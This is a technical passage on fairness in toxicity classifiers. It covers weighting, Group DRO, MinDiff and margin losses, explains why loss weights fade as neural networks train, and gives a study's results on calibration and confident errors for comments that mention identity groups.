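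The algorithm's main drawback is that it trains the model repeatedly. For equalised odds with G groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it stops after at most 16B² ln(4G + 1)/ν² rounds, where ν is the tolerance for stopping. They also prove that the violation of each constraint on the training data exceeds ε by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.01, keeping that excess to about 2 points requires B = 50, which gives a limit of about 880 million rounds for two groups. That is a worst case, and two rounds with B = 1 were enough in the example, but even a few dozen rounds would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

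The mixture also decides some comments at random. In the example, the two classifiers disagree about 150 identity comments and 40 background comments, which together make up nearly one comment in ten. Two users who post the same sentence can therefore get different results, which is hard to defend in an appeal.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search for developers who need a single classifier. It trains one classifier for each of many fixed settings of the multipliers and keeps the best. With two groups and only FPRs to equalise, the grid has one dimension, as in Zeng and colleagues' rule. For equalised odds with four groups, it has six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

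A random search is cheaper in that case. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, argue that methods based on a game between two players are often unstable, sensitive to their settings and costly, especially when groups differ in size. They wanted to predict kidney failure without missing more cases among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. They kept the weights from the reductions method but dropped the game. In their version, a patient in one penalised group who goes on to kidney failure gets the weight

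1 + λ_g n_g/m_g

where n_g is the size of the group and m_g is the number of its members whose kidneys fail. Their program draws up to 400 random sets of λ values, trains a model for each, and keeps the set with the best combined score for accuracy and fairness. With five-fold cross-validation, which repeats each training on five different subsets of the data, 400 draws require 2,000 training runs. That is practical for their logistic regression but not for a large network. They report much smaller disparities with no appreciable loss of overall fit.

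The developer chooses a trade-off between accuracy and fairness instead of setting a maximum gap. The score also counts a gap only when a group does worse than the reference group, so there is no penalty if the group ends up doing better.

### Group DRO

Some training methods adjust weights automatically but pursue a different goal. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to make the highest average loss of any group as low as possible. Each group has a share q_g of the total weight, and the algorithm updates the shares during training:

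q_g ← q_g exp(ηℓ_g) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(ηℓⱼ)

Here ℓ_g is the group's average loss and η is a step size. The update resembles the one for the multipliers, but it depends on the group's loss, which includes missed abuse, rather than on its FPR.

In the two-group example, the unweighted model has an average log loss of 0.29 on identity comments and 0.15 on background comments. Group DRO would therefore give more weight to all identity comments, both toxic and harmless, so their threshold would stay at 0.5.

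Developers often split the groups by label as well, which can increase false positives. The table shows one update starting from equal shares, with a large step size of 1 to make the effect visible.

| Cell | Average log loss | New share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, identity mentioned | 0.18 | 15% |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 0.62 | 23% |
| Harmless, background | 0.05 | 13% |
| Toxic, background | 1.39 | 49% |

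Toxic comments are rarer, so the model predicts them less well and Group DRO shifts weight towards them. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal total weight already puts the threshold for identity comments at their base rate of 0.25, and Group DRO lowers it to 0.18. Harmless comments start to gain weight only once the model does about as badly on them as on toxic ones.

### MinDiff

MinDiff, a method from Google, targets false positives by adding a penalty to the loss when the scores of harmless examples depend on the group. It leaves the weights unchanged. Prost and Beutel (2020) explain in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* that Google rarely knows which demographic group a user belongs to, so it often cannot apply a separate threshold to each group. MinDiff needs group labels only during training, and only for a small sample. Google had previously trained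 classifiers against an adversary, a second model that tries to guess the group, but this too often ruined the classifier. By 2020 Google had used MinDiff to improve several of its content-moderation classifiers.

The first version penalised the correlation between score and group, which in effect made the mean and variance of the scores equal across groups. That isn't enough to equalise FPRs. Suppose 80% of one group's harmless comments score 0.2 and the rest score 0.7, while half of another group's score 0.1 and half score 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, but at a threshold of 0.6 their FPRs are 20% and zero.

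The later version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole distributions:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(s, r)]

The scores s and s′ are random draws from one group's harmless examples, and r and r′ are draws from the other's. The function k measures how close two scores are, and a common choice is exp(−(s − r)²/2σ²). If the distributions are identical, the three terms cancel. With σ = 0.1, MMD² for the two groups above is about 0.66, so the penalty detects the difference. Prost and Beutel found that this version closed more of the FPR gap on an academic benchmark and reduced accuracy less.

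Identical score distributions give equal FPRs at every threshold, which helps when many products use the same scores with different thresholds. Requiring identical distributions is stricter than necessary for a platform with one threshold. The penalty is symmetric, so MinDiff can close a gap by raising the scores of harmless background comments as well as by lowering those of harmless identity comments.

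### The GAP loss

Group Accuracy Parity, or GAP, penalises differences in accuracy. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, developed it after finding that a classifier based on BERT was 90.4% accurate on tweets by white authors and 84.5% accurate on tweets by African American authors. They inferred the authors' race from dialect. The loss is

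GAP = (WCE₁ − WCE₂)²

where WCE is a group's average log loss after weighting the two labels by the inverse of their frequency.

Groups can have equal accuracy but very unequal FPRs, and these tweets are an extreme case. Annotators labelled 96% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 75% of those in Standard American English. A classifier that flagged every tweet in African American English would be 96% accurate on them, with an FPR of 100%. The label weights give such a classifier a high loss, but they also mean that GAP no longer measures plain accuracy.

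Minimising GAP doesn't always minimise the accuracy gap between groups, although Gupta and colleagues state that it does. Suppose both labels are equally common. If a model gives the true label a probability of 0.6 on every example from one group, its log loss is 0.51 and its accuracy is 100%. If it gives the true label 0.9 on 80% of another group's examples and 0.12 on the rest, its log loss is also 0.51, but its accuracy is 80%. GAP is therefore zero, while the accuracy gap is 20 percentage points. In the paper's experiments, GAP balanced accuracy across groups better than other losses that a network can train on directly.

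A model that is equally bad for both groups would also satisfy GAP, so the developer has to combine GAP with ordinary accuracy. Gupta and colleagues point out that the strength of such a penalty has no simple relation to the amount of fairness it produces. They trained a second network that generates the classifier's parameters for any chosen trade-off, so a platform can compare trade-offs without retraining for each one.

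### When training finds the best fair classifier

A training method can meet a fairness target and still make more errors than necessary. The standard for comparison is the best fair classifier, the one with the lowest expected cost among all those that meet the target. Zeng and colleagues show that group weights can produce this classifier when there are two groups and the model is given each example's group.

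Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extended this to several traits at once, and to models that don't know the group. They prove that weights specific to each example are enough. For equal FPRs, a harmless example x gets the weight c + Q(x) and a toxic one gets 1 − c − Q(x), with

Q(x) = Σ_g (λ_g − Λa_g) γ_g(x)

The constant c is 0.5 if both types of error count equally, and a_g is group g's share of all harmless examples. The factor γ_g(x) is the probability that x is harmless and belongs to group g, divided by the overall share of such examples. The two weights add up to 1, so the threshold for x is c + Q(x). A comment that only hints at a group gets a smaller correction than an otherwise similar one that names it. If the model receives the group as an input, every comment in the group has the same threshold and the rule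 becomes an ordinary group weight. The result also applies to targets for the ratio of FPRs.

Yang and colleagues treat every combination of traits as a separate group. Checking each trait on its own can miss a disparity. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, and the FPR is 10% for Black women and white men but 2% for Black men and white women, each race and each sex averages 6%. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of traits. Comments that may or may not mention each of nine identities fall into 512 groups, most of which would have too few examples to measure an FPR. Yang and colleagues also give a version that constrains each trait separately.

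The theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist, but the developer still has to find them and estimate the probabilities from limited data. Yang and colleagues used a grid search in tests on census and COMPAS data. Their method usually gave a better trade-off than the reductions method for equal flag rates and equal true positive rates, especially when the model did not see race or sex.

These results concern the number of wrong decisions, but training a network requires a smooth loss. In November 2026, Song and colleagues worked out when a smooth loss with a smooth fairness penalty leads to the same decisions as the original objective. For convex losses, this again depends on slopes at a score of 0.5, but of both the loss and the penalty. If the fairness goal is equal flag rates, one condition is that switching the label changes the slope of the loss by as much as switching the group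 changes the slope of the penalty. Making the penalty twice as steep as it should be has the same effect as doubling its strength. A developer who sets the strength by measuring the gap would correct for this anyway.

A more serious problem is that a penalty can be too strong for the loss to have a minimum. Song and colleagues analysed a common design that adds λ(g − π)s to the log loss, where g is 1 for group members and 0 for everyone else, π is the group's share of the data, and s is the score in log-odds. Suppose a comment certainly mentions the group and is toxic with probability h. The ideal score, converted back to a probability, is

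q = h − λ(1 − π)

This value must lie between 0 and 1. If the comment is 2% likely to be toxic and the group makes up 10% of the data, λ can be at most 0.02/0.9 = 0.022. A penalty that weak raises the group's threshold only from 0.50 to 0.52. If λ is any larger, training can reduce the loss indefinitely by pushing the comment's score down. In Song and colleagues' simulation, which had few cases this close to certain, the limit was 1.18, and results became much worse above it.

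Most comments in toxicity data are almost certainly harmless, so this design suits such data poorly. Multiplying the log loss by positive weights avoids the problem, because a weighted log loss cannot fall below zero. Replacing the log loss with an exponential loss, which has no such limit, also solves it.

Song and colleagues cover equal flag rates and equal true positive rates, but not equal false positive rates. Swapping the two labels turns equal true positive rates into equal false positive rates, so the second set of conditions carries over. That set does not extend to MinDiff with MMD or to GAP, because the penalties in those methods compare whole groups instead of adding up a loss for each example.

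## Making the weights take effect in a neural network

The earlier calculations assumed that the model has to give some harmless and toxic comments the same score. But a large network can often memorise its training comments and score each one separately. The ideal score is then 0 for a harmless comment and 1 for a toxic one, whatever the weight. A developer can therefore triple the loss on harmless comments, train for a long time and get almost the same classifier as without the extra weight.

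### Two comments and a weight of 10

A small model shows how the weight's effect fades. It has one feature, x, which might measure hostile wording, and is trained on two comments, a toxic one at x = 1 and a harmless one at x = −1. The model's log-odds of toxicity are kx + c, so it flags comments with x above −c/k. Both k and c start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the total loss, here by 0.01 times the slope at each step.

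With w = 1, the boundary stays at x = 0 by symmetry. With w = 10 on the harmless comment, it first moves far towards the toxic comment, then drifts back.

| Steps | Boundary, w = 1 | Boundary, w = 10 | Log loss on the toxic comment, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |

A new harmless comment at x = 0.25 escapes a flag after 1,000 steps but not after 10,000.

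The weight pushes the harmless comment's log-odds about ln 10, or 2.3, further from zero than the toxic comment's. After 10,000 steps, the toxic comment's log-odds are 5.3 and the harmless comment's are −7.6. After a million steps, they are 9.9 and −12.2. The gap stays the same, but both log-odds keep moving away from zero because log loss always falls a little further when correct scores become more extreme. The gap therefore matters less and less.

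The boundary is heading for the midpoint, which is as far as possible from the nearest comment on either side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on log loss approaches this maximum-margin boundary whenever a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly. After t steps the parameters are

θ(t) = θ* log t + ρ(t)

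where θ* is the maximum-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary supply nearly all of the remaining loss, so they alone determine its direction.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights cannot change this limit. A weight of 10 acts like ten copies of an example, but the copies are all in the same place, so the nearest examples do not move.

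Training converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The distance from that direction shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. In the small model, a hundred times as many steps moved the boundary only from 0.18 to 0.10. A weight can therefore still have some effect when the training loss is already tiny.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to weighted losses. It showed that weights affect how fast training approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. If a linear model cannot separate some of the data, the weights keep their effect on that part. The paper's results for neural networks assume a simplified design without the constant terms that most networks include, so they apply to a model like BERT only by analogy.

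### The experiments that revealed the problem

Byrd and Lipton (2019) first showed the effect in realistic networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They varied the relative weights of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, they measured the share of test images the network labelled as dogs.

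Early in training, the share depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 epochs, it had no clear relation to them for most of the ratios. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. But there is little sign that the weights mattered more than the random starting points.

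Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no rule could label every image correctly. The weights still made little difference, because the network memorised the wrong labels too. Raters of toxicity data often disagree, but their disagreement doesn't keep a weight effective if the network can memorise each comment's label.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect of the loss weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Both are common ways of preventing overfitting. Removing images of one class from the training set also changed the predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo that change.

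Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog test and found that the weights' effect had vanished by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of it, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. It may therefore not help with toxicity data, where harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones.

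### The same fading on Civil Comments

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments until the training loss was about 0.001. They split the comments into four groups, by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned an identity, and tracked the accuracy of the worst group. Multiplying the loss on toxic comments by 7.85, to balance the two labels, improved that accuracy at first, but by the end of training it was no better than without weights.

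This is the closest evidence for the classifiers discussed here, but the extra weight was on toxic comments. Extra weight on harmless comments that mention an identity group would presumably fade in the same way, and the theory gives no reason to expect otherwise.

LaBonte and colleagues got better results by discarding harmless comments until three remained for each toxic one, then sampling the two labels equally often. Accuracy on the worst group was 77.6%, higher than with any of the standard balancing methods they tried. Removing examples, unlike weighting them, can change which ones lie nearest the decision boundary. To reduce false positives against a group, a developer could instead remove some of the toxic comments that mention it, but these are often the rarest examples in the data.

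### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

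They explain this with a simplified model in which a network learns each distinction at a speed that depends on how many examples support it. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the extra time needed for the last distinction, as a multiple of the time for the first, is

√R − 1 without weights, and √2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1 with them.

For R = 10, these are 2.16 and 0.13. The second formula weights each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. The final solution is the same either way, so the whole benefit comes before training finishes. The analysis uses squared loss instead of log loss and covers only the training data.

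By analogy, a network should learn the many abusive comments containing "gay" before it learns the few harmless ones, and a weight should make it learn the harmless ones sooner. Without a weight, stopping training early could increase false positives. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that BERT's average accuracy levelled off at around epoch 5, but its accuracy on examples that contradict the usual pattern kept improving until about epoch 10.

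The stopping point then partly determines how much effect the weight has. A developer can choose the point with the lowest cost-weighted error on held-out comments. Wang and colleagues similarly kept the version of each network with the best weighted validation accuracy, and found that early stopping made weights more effective.

### Regularisation

L2 regularisation works by stopping the scores from growing without limit. In the two-comment model, suppose that the developer adds λ(k² + c²) to the loss. With w = 10, the boundary now settles at a fixed place:

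| Penalty λ | Final boundary, w = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 |

The effect of a given weight changes with the size of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object to this, because a weight that represents the relative harm of two errors should not depend on a setting that developers choose for other reasons. The developer has to tune the weight and the penalty together and check the result on held-out data. Dropout does not make the weights take effect, because it doesn't penalise large scores.

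### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of log loss rather than the size of the network. Once an example is well classified, its log loss falls exponentially as its score improves, so a constant factor such as 10 soon becomes unimportant. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, a simple version of which is 1/z for z above 1 and a scaled log loss below that, where z is the log-odds of the true label.

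In the two-comment model, training with this loss moves the boundary towards the point that minimises 1/z₁ + 10/z₂ for parameters of a fixed size, where z₁ belongs to the toxic comment and z₂ to the harmless one. At that point z₂/z₁ = 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15, so the boundary settles permanently at 0.37.

Because of the cube root, a weight has less effect than its size suggests. For one type of imbalanced data, Wang and colleagues prove that the weight should be roughly the cube of the usual one. In experiments on photographs of cats and dogs and of celebrities, they raised the usual weights to the power of 1.5 or 2. In networks that fitted every training example, their loss gave up to 9 percentage points higher test accuracy than weighted log loss.

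Those experiments used images, so a developer would have to test the loss on text. With this loss, the outputs are no longer log-odds of toxicity, so the earlier formula for converting scores back to probabilities doesn't apply.

### Changing the margin

A different approach is to set the distance between the boundary and each type of example directly. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, use the loss

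ω log(1 + exp(ι − Δz))

where ω is an ordinary weight, ι is added to the exponent, and Δ multiplies the log-odds. All three can differ by label and group. Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear models on separable data, ω and ι lose their effect in the long run and only Δ still matters.

An example with a smaller Δ gets a larger margin because it needs a more extreme score to reach the same loss. Setting Δ to 0.5 for the harmless comment and 1 for the toxic one makes the harmless comment's margin twice as large as the toxic one's and puts the boundary at 0.33.

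At the start of training, however, Δ acts like an ordinary weight, so a value of 0.5 halves the harmless comment's influence. The multiplier therefore first moves the boundary in the wrong direction, then in the right one. Kini and colleagues use ι to offset this early effect.

They tested the group version on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background misleads a classifier much as an identity word does. They trained each network for 300 epochs.

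| Loss | Average error gap between backgrounds | Accuracy of worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 25.3 points | 68.1% |
| Added term only | 24.0 points | 70.1% |
| Multiplier and added term | 18.1 points | 76.7% |
| Group DRO | 16.3 points | 75.2% |
| Group DRO with multiplier and added term | 11.8 points | 78.9% |

The added term alone did little, as the theory predicts. The gap in the table averages the differences for both types of bird, so it is closer to equalised odds than to a gap in FPR. The method needs group labels only during training, but its multipliers have no simple link to how heavily a false positive is penalised. Wang and colleagues found the method sensitive to these multipliers. On their cats and dogs data, it reached only 58.6% accuracy with the published range of settings, and a wider search added 10 points.

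### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network is a linear model that turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score. A developer can freeze those earlier layers and retrain the last one on new examples. If there are many more examples than useful features, the last layer usually cannot fit every example, so the loss weights take effect again. Retraining only this layer also takes little compute, so a developer can try several weights.

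Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large the weight should be if the aim is to make the error rates of two classes equal. If the rarer class has a share π of the examples, the usual weight on it is r = (1 − π)/π. Their formula is

r + (r − 1)δ / (2π − δ)

where δ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. For data that are 8% toxic, the usual weight is 11.5. With ten useful features, the formula gives 12.2 for 1,000 comments and 29 for 100. With 62 or fewer, δ exceeds 2π and no weight makes the error rates equal.

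This weight goes on the toxic comments, so it increases false positives. It shows that a weight calculated for unlimited data can be too weak when the retraining set is small, but not how a developer should adjust w = 3.

The derivation assumes squared loss and simple bell-shaped clusters of data. In tests on images, Stromberg and colleagues counted only the combinations of features that explained 99% of the variation. There were three such combinations for celebrity photographs, 21% of which showed straight hair. With 20 retraining images, the formula raises the weight from the usual 3.8 to 5.3, and the larger weight gave a much lower error for the worse-off class. With 1,000 images, the usual weight was not the best either, so the formula is a starting point for tuning.

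### Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually fine-tune language models for a few epochs (three or four for BERT), which is a form of early stopping. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect.

In more recent results, weights also worked over short runs. Surana's group weights raised the BPSN AUC of all eight groups after only two epochs of fine-tuning DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) reports that removing class weights from a classifier of polarising text lowered its macro-F1, the average F1 over the classes, from 0.803 to 0.721.

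These studies used fairly small models. A larger language model may memorise a small set of comments in fewer epochs, so the weight could lose its effect sooner, though this is an inference from the theory. Training loss is a better guide than the number of epochs alone. If the loss is close to zero on both harmless and toxic comments, the weight may be losing its effect.

### A test to run before relying on a weight

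A developer can check for fading by training the same model three times, with w = 1, 3 and 10 on the harmless comments that mention a group. After every epoch, they measure the group's FPR on held-out comments at a threshold of 0.5 and plot one curve for each weight. The runs should share starting parameters and order of examples, and should continue for several epochs beyond the planned stopping point.

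If the unweighted model is well calibrated, its FPRs for the group at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.91 are roughly where the curves for w = 3 and w = 10 should be.

If the curves stay apart near these targets, the weight is working. If they separate and then converge, the developer should stop training before they meet or use one of the other remedies. If they never separate, the network may be fitting the comments within the first epoch. Measuring several times per epoch would show whether an early effect was missed.

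The differences also have to be larger than the variation between random seeds, which the developer can measure by repeating the w = 1 run with a few seeds. The held-out set needs enough harmless comments about the group to measure the group's FPR reliably. The developer should plot the FNR as well.

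## Checking the weighted model: ranking, calibration and missed abuse

A weight can work as intended in training and still leave a group worse off. It can lower the scores of abusive comments and also raise those of a few harmless ones. In May 2026, Surana looked for these side effects by training the same network in three ways and comparing the results.

### What Surana compared

Surana took 200,000 Civil Comments and set aside 20,000 for tuning and 20,000 for testing. Every version fine-tuned DistilBERT for two epochs. The plain version used ordinary log loss. The weighted version weighted each comment inversely to the number of comments with its combination of identity and label, capped the weights at 50, and counted a comment that mentions several identities only under the first. The last version used Group DRO.

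The inverse-size weights balance the cells, so they do not only penalise false positives. In the ideal case they lower every group's threshold to its base rate, which by itself increases wrongful flags. Harmless comments about a group can benefit only relative to the background. Judging by the percentages in the paper, about a third of the test comments that mention white people are toxic, so balancing the labels roughly doubles their odds of toxicity. About 7% of background comments are toxic, so balancing multiplies their odds by about 13. The odds for comments about white people therefore fall by a factor of six or seven relative to the background.

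### Scores moved between groups

The ranking changed as this calculation predicts. The table covers the four groups with enough toxic test comments to measure both kinds of AUC.

| Group mentioned | Plain: BPSN AUC | Plain: BNSP AUC | Weighted: BPSN AUC | Weighted: BNSP AUC | Group DRO: BPSN AUC | Group DRO: BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.780 | 0.948 | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.855 |
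| Male | 0.865 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Female | 0.880 | 0.954 | 0.940 | 0.852 | 0.892 | 0.926 |
| Christian | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.972 | 0.831 | 0.938 | 0.903 |

With the weights, the chance that a harmless comment about white people ranks as more toxic than a toxic background comment fell from 22% to 12%. But the chance that a toxic comment about white people ranks as less toxic than a harmless background comment rose from 5% to 17%. The BNSP AUC fell by more than the BPSN AUC rose for all four groups, with both the weights and Group DRO.

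The subgroup AUC stayed about the same, so the network got no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds of every comment that mentions white people would have a similar effect, because it would leave the ranking of comments within the group unchanged, raise the BPSN AUC and lower the BNSP AUC. The overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with the weights and to 0.928 with Group DRO.

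At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted model had a smaller gap between a group's error rate and the background's for some groups and a larger one for others. The gap shrank from 9.3 to 6.9 percentage points for comments that mention Muslims, from 16.5 to 12.6 for gay or lesbian people, and from 3.8 to 1.7 for Christians. It grew from 16.7 to 22.8 points for Black people, and slightly for white people, men and women. The test set has only 146 comments that mention Black people, so a change of six points amounts to about nine comments.

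These gaps are also hard to interpret because they combine false positives with misses. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, point out that equalised odds and equal accuracy generally conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 3% and an FNR of 40% in every group. Its overall error rate is 5.6% on a background that is 7% toxic and 15.6% on a group that is 34% toxic, a ten-point gap caused entirely by the difference in base rates. Surana does not report FPR or FNR separately, so the gaps cannot show whether the weights reduced false positives at a threshold of 0.5.

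### Calibration by group

To measure calibration, Surana sorted the scores into 15 bins of equal width and averaged the distance between the mean score and the toxic share in each bin, giving more weight to bins that held more scores. The calibration gap is a group's error on this measure minus the background's.

| Group mentioned | Gap, plain | Gap, weighted | Gap, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
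| Black | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Jewish | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Muslim | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
| Male | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Female | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Christian | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 |

The weights widened the gap in calibration error between background comments and comments about every group, and roughly tripled it for comments about white and Black people. The weighted model's scores for comments about white people differ from the true frequencies by about 26 percentage points on average, so a moderator can no longer read them as probabilities. Group DRO removed the gaps, but only by making calibration on background comments as poor as on comments about the groups. Its calibration error on background comments was 0.118, compared with 0.010 for plain training and 0.025 for the weighted version.

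Small groups inflate this measure. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 83 scores evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold five or six comments, and chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 0.13. Real scores cluster near zero, where chance matters less, but the error of 0.134 for the 83 comments about Jewish people could still be partly noise. Each bootstrap resample adds more noise. For comments about white people under plain training, the measured error of 0.077 is near the bottom of the 95% interval, which runs from 0.064 to 0.144. However, noise cannot explain a rise from 0.077 to 0.232 on the same test comments.

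### Confident errors

The weighted version gave most harmless comments lower scores and a few of them extremely high ones. Surana checked this for three groups.

| Harmless comments that mention | Average score, plain → weighted | Share above 0.9 | Share above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.214 → 0.129 | 0.5% → 10.4% | 0% → 3.8% |
| Muslims | 0.147 → 0.082 | 0.5% → 5.4% | 0% → 2.5% |
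| Gay or lesbian people | 0.167 → 0.076 | 0% → 6.4% | 0% → 4.3% |

A platform that automatically deletes every comment scored above 0.9 would wrongly delete about one in ten harmless comments about white people, up from one in 200. The BPSN AUC still improved because it averages over all the harmless comments, and most of their scores fell. Group DRO produced a similar tail of high scores, with 1.5% to 3.3% of these comments above 0.99.

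The score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Another comment, which insulted the Nazis who marched in Charlottesville, went from 0.88 to 0.99. The percentages of comments scoring above 0.99 are imprecise because they represent only about seven, five and four comments. But plain training put none of the roughly 480 harmless comments in these groups above 0.99, and the increase appears in all three groups.

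Overfitting is a likely cause, though Surana did not test for it. Each harmless comment about white people counted roughly 90 times as much in training as a harmless background comment. When a few thousand comments carry that much weight, a network can fit them very closely and then give extreme scores to similar new comments, whether or not those scores are right. Because the weights double the odds, they alone should have raised the average score of harmless comments about white people, but it fell. A milder weight, such as 3 on a group's harmless comments, might not have this effect, and counting the high scores would show whether it does.

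### Why simple repairs failed

Surana tried three corrections that leave the trained network unchanged. Temperature scaling divides every comment's log-odds by one number, T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 does not change. The same T applies to every group, so it cannot correct comments about white people without distorting background comments, which make up nine-tenths of the data. The best T for all three versions was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. This is more surprising for Group DRO, whose scores were miscalibrated everywhere. Surana's explanation is that the Group DRO model's confidence was no longer related to whether its predictions were correct.

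Surana set a separate threshold for each group to bring its total error rate close to the background's, but this did little for the plainly trained network. The gap for comments about white people went from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for comments about Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. A threshold can correct a group whose scores are all too high, but not one whose toxic and harmless comments have overlapping scores. The subgroup AUC for comments about white people is 0.763, and with that much overlap, any threshold misclassifies at least 8% of them, compared with about 5% of the background. Thresholds could more easily equalise FPRs, which Surana did not try.

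The remaining correction was abstention, in which the system decides only the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to moderators. For the plainly trained network, this worked very well on average:

| Share of comments the system decides | Overall error rate | Error gap, white | Error gap, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points |
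| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points |

Abstention removes errors near the middle of the scale, but many of the errors on comments about white people were confident. With enough confident errors, abstention can even raise a group's error rate. Suppose a system gets 20 of a group's 100 comments wrong, and 15 of those errors are confident. If it abstains on the 30 least certain comments, which include the other five errors, it gets 15 of the remaining 70 wrong. The error rate rises from 20% to about 21%.

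Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem in five image and text datasets, including Civil Comments. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, leaving half the cases undecided raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. They also proved that, if confidence follows a common symmetric pattern, abstaining lowers accuracy in any group the model gets wrong more than half the time. Their groups are split by label, so the result can apply to missed abuse. In the two-group example, a weight of 3 made the classifier miss 64% of the toxic comments that mention the identity. If its confidence followed that pattern, abstaining would raise the share it missed among the toxic comments it still classified.

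The two studies got different results with Group DRO. Jones and colleagues found that with it, abstention lowered the error rate for every group, while in Surana's test the error rate rose as the system left more cases undecided. Surana's version had trouble in training and ended with 83% of the group weight on background comments, so the failure may be due more to that run than to the method.

### Recalibrating by group

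A correction that depends on both the score and the group can fix calibration errors that a single temperature cannot. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, the goal of making scores match frequencies within many overlapping groups at once. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, applied it to a DistilBERT classifier trained on Civil Comments. They fitted small decision trees to held-out comments, using the classifier's score and the groups mentioned as inputs. For example, a tree might lower scores only for comments that mention white people and score above 0.9. The calibration error for the worst of eight groups fell from 0.119 to 0.025, compared with 0.071 when they corrected only each group's average score.

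Jin and colleagues did not start from a network trained with group weights. Recalibrating such a network would remove the distortion the weights were meant to create, so comments about a frequently attacked group would get higher scores again. The developer would then have to apply the group's higher threshold to the recalibrated scores, as they would for a network trained with a uniform weight. Recalibration makes scores match how often comments are actually toxic, but it does little to help the classifier distinguish toxic from harmless comments about the same group.

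### Who bears the missed abuse

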